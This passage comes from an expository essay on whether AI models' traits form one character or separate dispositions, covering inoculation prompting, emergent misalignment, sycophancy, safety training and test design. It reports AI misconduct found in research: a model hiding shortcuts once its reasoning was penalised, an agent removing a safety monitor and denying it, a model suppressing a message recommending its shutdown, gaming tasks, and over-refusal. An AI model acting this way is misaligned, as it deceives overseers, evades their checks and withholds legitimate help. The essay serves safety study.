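Their clearest demonstration uses two harmless traits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. A model trained on school maths answers rewritten to show both traits also shows both on other subjects. But when they inoculated against Spanish by starting every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and often in capitals, although the training contained no capitalised English answers. In a small Qwen model, 75% of answers were in capitalised English under one test prompt and 35% under another, compared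 with 2% or less without inoculation. Inoculating against capitals worked better, with at least 96% of answers in ordinary Spanish.

Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the unwanted trait unsurprising. Fine-tuning lowers the training error, which is −ln p for an answer of probability p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's probability of answering in Spanish is normally 0.001, but 0.99 when it is told to. The error due to the language is then 6.9 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. When the instruction is present, a stronger tendency to use Spanish would barely lower the error, so training hardly changes that tendency. Training still has to teach the capitals, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

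Two further results fit this explanation. To prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, the instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. An instruction that only mentions writing code doesn't work. After the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" also worked as an inoculation.

Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced the emergent misalignment caused by examples of insecure code and of cheating on tasks. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the instruction was absent, so they learned the narrow habit without most of the broader misalignment. The instruction also reduced misalignment from examples that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats even these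 answers as signs of bad intent. Another possibility is that any answer an assistant wouldn't normally give moves the model away from its usual character, and that an instruction to be evil explains most such departures.

### When one instruction brings out both traits

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on sycophancy. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praises the user, agrees, and works through the solution. As a side effect, the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Most instructions asserting that the user was correct reduced this. Instructions to praise the user mostly didn't, but they reduced how much the model praised people. Training can therefore affect praise and agreement separately, as other researchers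 had already done with steering. However, the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. One instruction that worked began "Behave as if", and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues also give a formula for when inoculation should work:

change in a trait = k × (its level in the training answers − the level the instruction already brings out)

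The change here is the change on prompts without the instruction, and k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to those prompts. In 32 measurements covering eight traits, k was consistently close to 1.

The formula explains why inoculation worked in one case and failed in another. When the training answers were both playful and brief, inoculating against brevity left the model almost as playful as ordinary training did, with almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, but brief answers aren't especially playful. Suppose the training answers score 80 for empathy, the untrained model scores 40, and an instruction to be playful raises the model's score to 75. If k is 1, the model's empathy rises by 5 points instead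 of 40.

Inoculation can separate two traits only if some instruction already brings out one without the other. When it succeeds, the model probably distinguished the traits before training, at least in following instructions. Playfulness and empathy behaved more like two facets of a broader trait than separate traits.

### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the activations instead of the prompts. Researchers find a direction d for the unwanted concept, such as malice, and scale it to length 1. While the model trains, they replace the activation h at chosen layers with

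h − (h · d)d

This removes the part of h that lies along d. Strengthening malice along that direction can no longer lower the training error, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing this part and run the model normally.

This method suppresses the unwanted trait during training, while inoculation brings it out, but with either one, strengthening the trait no longer helps the model fit the training data. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, steer the model towards the unwanted trait while it trains, which is closer to inoculation. Suppression and steering both work on activations, so they depend on finding the right direction. If the network can also represent malice in a way the researchers haven't found, training may strengthen that representation instead.

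### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave well on everything else by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and Turner's team found distinct directions for narrow and broad misalignment, and that fine-tuning learned the broad kind by default.

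Soligo, Turner and colleagues give two reasons why models learn the broad solution by default. It is more efficient, meaning that a change of a given size fits the training examples better. It is also more stable, so small disturbances degrade it less.

A toy model illustrates the first advantage. Let a model's tendency to give bad medical advice be 2w + u, where w affects its advice on every subject and u affects only medicine. The 2 represents the greater influence that pre-training has given w. Both numbers start at 0, and fitting the examples requires 2w + u = 5. Ordinary training changes each number in proportion to its effect, so it ends with w = 2 and u = 1. The tendency to give bad advice on other subjects, 2w, therefore rises to 4. The narrow solution, w = 0 and u = 5, fits the examples just as well but requires a larger change, of length 5 instead of √5 (about 2.2).

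Zhang and colleagues tried to reach other solutions by varying the training schedule. They found no strong cases of a model that fit its training examples equally well but behaved better on other subjects. This result agrees with the toy model, but Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

A model can be trained to give bad medical advice without becoming generally malicious, so the two traits are separable. But training them apart takes extra effort, which suggests that they share part of a basis, because separating two independent habits should take none. The difficulty of separating two traits is better evidence about their basis than the fact that they can be separated, because training can create a separation that wasn't there before.

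### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can adjust how friendly a model sounds without affecting what it says, as they often assume. They rewrote responses from real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the results.

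The warm models made more mistakes in every area tested. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on popular falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The warm models also became more sycophantic, with error rates 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief along with the question.

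Ibrahim and colleagues checked four other explanations:

- **General damage:** warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them.
- **Length:** warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- **Fine-tuning as such:** three models trained on cold, terse versions of the same answers changed by anything from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
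- **The training method:** simply instructing models to be warm had similar effects, though they were smaller and less consistent.

The comparison with cold answers is the most useful because it uses the same conversations and the same amount of training, which makes drift an unlikely explanation for the extra errors. Warmth and accuracy therefore seem to be linked, and the link remained when Ibrahim and colleagues tried to keep the content fixed, though they acknowledge that cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth. They had expected the link because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from what people write.

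The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warm models are easier to trick into harmful answers. To test whether the training data was responsible, Cheung and Yang rewrote the examples so that the users were disagreeable and the model responded warmly while calming things down. Training on these conversations made four models harder to trick. Perhaps ordinary examples of warmth also teach a model to give way, because they contain few users it would be unwise to please. If so, part of the link between warmth and giving way comes from the examples rather than the model's weights.

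### A penalty on written reasoning

Avoiding improper shortcuts and being open about the ones taken are two tracks of honesty, and an accident at Google separated them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

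If these are shares of all the model's shortcuts, the silent share rose partly because open shortcuts fell. Out of every 100 original shortcuts, about 89 were open and 11 were silent. A 61% fall leaves about 35 open ones, so the silent share would have risen to 24% even if the number of silent ones had not changed. A share of 36.4% requires about 20 silent shortcuts, up from 11, so they would also have become considerably more common.

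The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning. A company that judged honesty by what the model wrote would have seen an improvement, although the model had become less open. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The two tracks might still have shared a basis before the run. The penalty directly rewarded silence about shortcuts, so training could have added a habit of not mentioning them without changing whatever had linked the tracks. The evidence also comes from a single accidental run, not a controlled experiment.

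### Whether a trait is masked or gone

Packing material stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Training could do something similar to a trait, so that a model stops behaving badly but keeps the basis of the bad behaviour. (The silent shortcuts weren't masked in this sense, because the model went on taking them. Only the written evidence disappeared.)

A masked trait should differ from a removed one in two ways. First, some new prompts should bring it back, and the same prompts should not produce it in a model that never had the trait. An instruction to act like a villain is a poor test, because a model that never had the trait may follow it too. Second, retraining should restore the trait quickly, because it only has to undo the mask.

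Dubiński and colleagues looked for the first difference in models whose emergent misalignment seemed to have been prevented or removed. They asked the usual test questions with and without cues from the training data. For the first two models in the table, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as code. For the third, it was a remark that the answer was for a class.

| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
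|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% good answers | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching and similar purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues alone weren't enough to produce misaligned answers. The original GPT-4o gave none when told to format its answers as code, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none when told the answer was for a class. The third result qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code is harmless if the user asks for it, although GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment in the same test.

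Dubiński and colleagues treat all three as cases of hidden misalignment, but in the second, retraining removed most of the trait. With the same cue, a GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, compared with 0.41% after retraining. Retraining worked less well in a 2025 Anthropic experiment they describe, on models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on tasks. Safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

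Inoculation can leave surprising triggers for the trait it suppresses. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on facts from Hitler's biography with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers restored the instruction. It was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so the models evidently responded more to the wording than to the meaning.

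"Masked" may be the wrong word for these inoculated models, because they may never have had a general disposition to act like Hitler. A glass, by contrast, is fragile before anyone packs it. It is simpler to say the models acquired a more limited disposition to act like Hitler when certain words appear. Retraining an already misaligned model is a better example of possible masking, because the model had the general disposition before it was retrained.

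In either case, the cue brings out more than one kind of bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data, much as in ordinary emergent misalignment. The remedies therefore limited when the bad traits appeared but did not separate them from one another.

The source and content of training answers can affect how much misalignment remains. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under its inoculation instruction when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on ordinary answers and 3.1% after training on answers that included the writer's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for each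 false answer, so training is less likely to teach the model a bad character.

The evidence on the second difference, how quickly a trait returns, is thinner. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but much of this effect depended on the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. Other reports of very fast recovery may need the same check.

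The cycles don't settle whether the trait was masked, because a model that never had it can learn it too. A better test would train a recovered model and an untouched copy of the original on the same bad examples, and count how many each needs before it misbehaves. A third copy, first given as much harmless training as the recovered model, would show whether training in general makes a model easier to corrupt. If the recovered model needed far fewer bad examples than both of the others, the trait was probably masked.

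## What unity or fragmentation means for training and testing models

A company has to train and test its cautious model before anyone knows how that caution is organised, and each of the four views implies a different approach.

If a model has one character, its developers should train a few central traits, such as honesty and concern for others, and expect the rest to follow. They should also treat one bad trait as a warning about the others. For example, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If that agent has one character, its developers should look for bad behaviour everywhere, even in its medical advice. But if its traits are a bundle of separate dispositions, the developers have learned little beyond those two faults, and each track of a trait needs its own training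 examples and its own test.

On the hierarchical view, the company should test a few tracks under every broad factor. It can learn more by testing a new factor than by running a second test under the same one, which mostly confirms the first. The pattern view has clear implications only for testing. The company should sample behaviour about as widely as users' requests vary, and repeat this after any training, because present behaviour is not enough to predict what training will change.

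### Published descriptions of how a model should behave

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies are partly betting that a model's traits will be unified, since no document can cover every request. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Ryle's careful driver has this sort of readiness, since he is prepared for a runaway donkey without having rehearsed for one.

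In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the spec's five values as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The update also cuts back guidance to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI treats as style. Mowshowitz thinks this is a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a style. If traits are separate habits, training a model less in curiosity should only make it less curious. But if a model has one character, love of humanity could help support its other traits, and cutting it could also weaken the model's care for its users.

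The new Model Spec divides caution among several values. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them, minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. That covers the nerve agent and the folder with no backup. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about uncertainty, which covers the date of the minor battle. Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen process goes against the value of human agency, which means helping people choose and act for themselves. A model that learned some of these values better than others could do well on some tracks of caution and poorly on the rest.

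OpenAI doesn't seem to want all four tracks to change together. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. A user could presumably stop the model from asking before each deletion, but it would still refuse to help with a nerve agent.

Publishing a description doesn't show that the bet has succeeded, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide better evidence, since they got a broad improvement by rewarding fifteen good traits at once, but their result doesn't show that rewarding two or three would be enough.

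### Safety training with 66 personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested a bolder hypothesis about unity in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained models on personality statements that never mention dangerous requests, then measured whether the models had become harder to misuse.

The statements came from a public collection of questionnaire items about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The main version used 66 statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", and the model had to reply that it did not agree. Merzouk and colleagues used latent adversarial training, which repeats two steps:

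1. A search finds a change δ to the model's activations h that pushes it as strongly as possible towards agreeing.
2. Training adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite that change.

In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

the largest value of error(h + δ), over all δ of length at most ε

where ε limits how hard the search can push. The hope is that a model that holds firm against this pressure will also resist users who try to trick it.

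In Qwen3-8B, harmful answers fell to nearly zero, both for direct requests and for five methods of tricking a model into complying. The training took minutes on a single graphics processor and used 66 examples, while the usual version of the method requires 4,947 harmful prompts. Mistral-7B was much less safe to begin with, and its rate of harmful answers to direct requests fell from 79% to 33%. The average reduction across direct requests and the five tricks was 82%. Both models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability.

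A defender of the single-character view could have predicted this, since considerate and conscientious people don't usually help with crimes. But Merzouk and colleagues also tried reversing the answers, so that the model learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". This could also make harmful answers rare, as could shuffling the answers at random or using statements about sociability and artistic interests. Unlike the main version, all these versions badly damaged the model's general ability by the time harmful answers had become rare.

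The content of the statements therefore affected how much ability the model kept, but training towards a nasty character also reduced harmful answers. Perhaps the damaged models were too incompetent to give harmful help. Incompetence can't explain the main version's safety, because that version stayed competent, but some of its safety may come from the adversarial training rather than from the traits.

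Another possibility is that the model just learned to say no. It refused 66% of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 53% before training, though the usual version of the method raised that rate to 99%. Training the model only to agree with desirable statements also made harmful answers rare, so a habit of disagreeing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the method increased needless refusals, which the company with the cautious model wants to reduce.

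To show that character was responsible, researchers would need to check whether the trained model also behaves more conscientiously in other ways, such as by finishing long tasks or asking before it deletes files. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction for disagreeing with bad statements with the direction for refusing harmful requests. A strong overlap would suggest that the training was mostly another way of teaching the model to refuse.

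### Repairing one failure at a time

Targeted repair rests on the opposite assumption. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty, in small open models. (This is Chen Yueh-Han, not Runjin Chen, who introduced persona vectors.) For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour, and built on the best results.

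Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers computed how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then combined these fractions by multiplying them and taking the root, so that three fractions a, b and c gave

overall score = ∛(a × b × c)

A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. So the agents couldn't score well by teaching a habit that worked on only one benchmark.

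The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark, but when they optimised several, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Repairing one kind of failure thus worked best when the training covered several of its tracks, much as we would expect on the hierarchical view.

A model trained to ignore misleading text could easily learn to ignore all added text, including a harmless request about formatting. To avoid this, the agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one. This was the best method for deception, and it closed 82% of the gap. Similar pairs might have stopped Tülu 3 from denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

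An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, plus the computing time for training. At that price, a company could afford to treat many traits as separate. But the agents could repair only failures they could measure, and Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the approach. If traits are fragmented, many failures probably have no benchmark.

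Repairing one failure can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore required Claude Sonnet 5 to address all ten failures together when it worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. The 65% probably overstates what this training achieved, because the early version had already had some relevant training and the result was the best of more than 50 attempts. The score also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

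### What a refusal test reveals about other traits

Suppose a developer has tested a model only on refusals and found it two standard deviations stricter than the average model. The developer wants to infer from this how the model does on contextual harm, truthfulness and irreversible actions.

The correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between their three factors give a rough answer for the first two. Squaring a correlation r gives the share of the variance in one trait that the other accounts for. If the traits follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a model that scores z on the first trait (here, z = 2) should on average score r × z on the second, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around that average.

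| | Contextual harm | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with refusal strictness (r) | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Variance accounted for (r²) | 42% | 0.01% |
| Expected score (r × 2) | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| Remaining spread | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Chance of being below average | 4% | 49% |

The refusal test is fairly reassuring about contextual harm, though it leaves 58% of the variance unexplained. It predicts truthfulness no better than chance. Irreversible actions have no column because none of the eight benchmarks tests them, so the developer has no basis for assuming that their correlation with refusal is either zero or high. The only way to find out whether the model asks before deleting a folder is to test it on tasks that involve deleting folders.

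Even the 4% may be too optimistic if the developer trained the model specifically to refuse, because such a model might not fit the pattern found across existing ones. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised the word list for a spelling test will do well on it, but the result will be a poor guide to how well the pupil reads.

Testing every factor needn't cost much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 prompts each, one for each factor, from less than 2% of the original prompts. On models they had held back, the short tests produced rankings that correlated with the full ones at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. They chose prompts by how much information each one gives:

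information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. If a is 2, a prompt that the model passes half the time gives 1 unit of information, while one it passes 95% of the time gives only 0.19. Spreading the same number of prompts over one pooled test of all eight benchmarks made it worse at ranking models on TruthfulQA, with the correlation falling from 0.73 to 0.60. That is a practical reason to keep a separate test for each factor.

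A single safety score can hide an increase in needless refusals, which is a worse problem than inefficiency. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusals, and only OR-Bench-Hard penalises needless ones. If a model became stricter on all requests, it might gain 10 points on each of the five and lose 30 on OR-Bench-Hard. With the other two scores unchanged, its average would rise by (50 − 30)/8, or 2.5 points. The model would look safer overall, even though it would refuse 30 more of every 100 harmless requests that look dangerous.

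Even a single benchmark may measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a way to check this for HarmBench. Researchers match models from different groups on their estimated ability to refuse, then see whether one group is still more likely to pass a particular prompt. If it is, the prompt measures something besides that ability.

### How much the situation matters

A developer also has to decide how many situations to test. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied this for unsanctioned behaviour, actions that a model takes on its own and people would disapprove of. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplace scenarios and collected 628,653 runs. In one scenario, the model sorted a chief executive's messages and could suppress a message that recommended shutting the model down.

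They also varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with people's and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included instructions to act independently and the date on which the scenario took place. They estimated the effect of each feature with the equation

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

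where b is the starting level for a given model in a given scenario and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds would raise a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour.

Misbehavior rates varied widely between scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one scenario where it handled a company's email. In two others where it had the same job but could leak confidential information instead, it did so once in nearly 3,000 runs. Across all 11 scenarios, its rates averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

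If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the typical error in estimating a model's average rate from k scenarios is about 30/√k percentage points, however many times we run each one. A thousand runs of one scenario would leave a typical error of about 30 points. Splitting those runs evenly across ten scenarios would reduce it to about 9.5 points, plus a small error from the limited number of runs. The developer should therefore spend most of the testing budget on new scenarios, even though repeating an old one is easier.

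Some effects were quite consistent despite the variation, which might otherwise suggest that a model has only local dispositions to misbehave. Where giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had a significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. So a test of how behaviour changes when a conflict appears may carry over to new situations better than the overall rate of such behaviour does. Mischel and Shoda made a similar point about children, whose patterns of reaction were more stable than their rankings.

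The models' misbehaviour also showed little sign of a common aim. Ryle's vain man should stop boasting if he learns that nobody can hear, but hints that an unsanctioned action wouldn't work had only a small effect on whether models took it. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but warn that the hints were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

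These rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Early versions of the scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some models misbehaved. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested.

### Testing again after fine-tuning

Even harmless training can worsen traits that nobody targeted, so developers should repeat the tests for every factor after any fine-tuning. If the training data included bad examples, they should also test with prompts that resemble those examples, even if they used inoculation prompting.

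Comparing total scores doesn't show whether two models fail on the same prompts. Among 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs whose abilities were too similar for a 40-prompt test to distinguish on any benchmark. In a typical pair, the two models still got different results on 1,052 of the 5,067 prompts, about a fifth. A fine-tuned model could likewise keep its old scores while failing on different requests, so developers should save the earlier answers and compare them with the new ones prompt by prompt.

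The same researchers tested two checks for changes in behaviour by instructing models to be extremely cautious, either on every request or only on some. The first check flags odd patterns of results, such as passing hard prompts but failing easy ones. It caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious only on some requests, but only 35% of those that were cautious on all of them, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. By design, it flagged 10% of unaltered models. The second check, which compares a model's new ability with its old one, caught 84% of the uniformly cautious models. Nobody has shown that either check works as well on changes caused by fine-tuning.

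### What each policy costs if its view is wrong

| Policy | Cost if its view is wrong |
|---|---|
| Train a general character and test a few central traits | Bad traits that didn't change with the rest go unnoticed |
| Train and test each track separately | Tests overlap, repairs disturb other traits, and tracks missing from the list get no training |
| Sample tests within and across factors | Factors found in other models don't fit this one, so whole groups of tracks go untested |
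| Test behaviour widely and ignore its basis | The next round of training causes changes that nobody expected |

A company can make different assumptions about the unity of traits in training and in testing. It is sensible to test as if traits were fragmented, because testers who wrongly assume unity can miss a dangerous fault. If the traits turn out to be unified, the extra tests mostly waste some prompts, and short tests keep that number small.

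Developers can't write training examples for every situation. Training a model on general values gives it at least a chance of behaving well in cases they didn't foresee, and they can use targeted training to repair the faults they find in testing. If the values don't spread from one track to another, developers lose some training effort but can still repair each track separately.

This policy is riskier if traits are unified, because mistakes in training one trait also spread to others. A developer who teaches warmth with examples in which the model always gives way to the user could get a model that gives way on drug doses and legal deadlines. Before training a central trait on a large scale, the developer should therefore train it in a small copy of the model and run the full set of tests on that copy, including tests of traits that seem unrelated to it.
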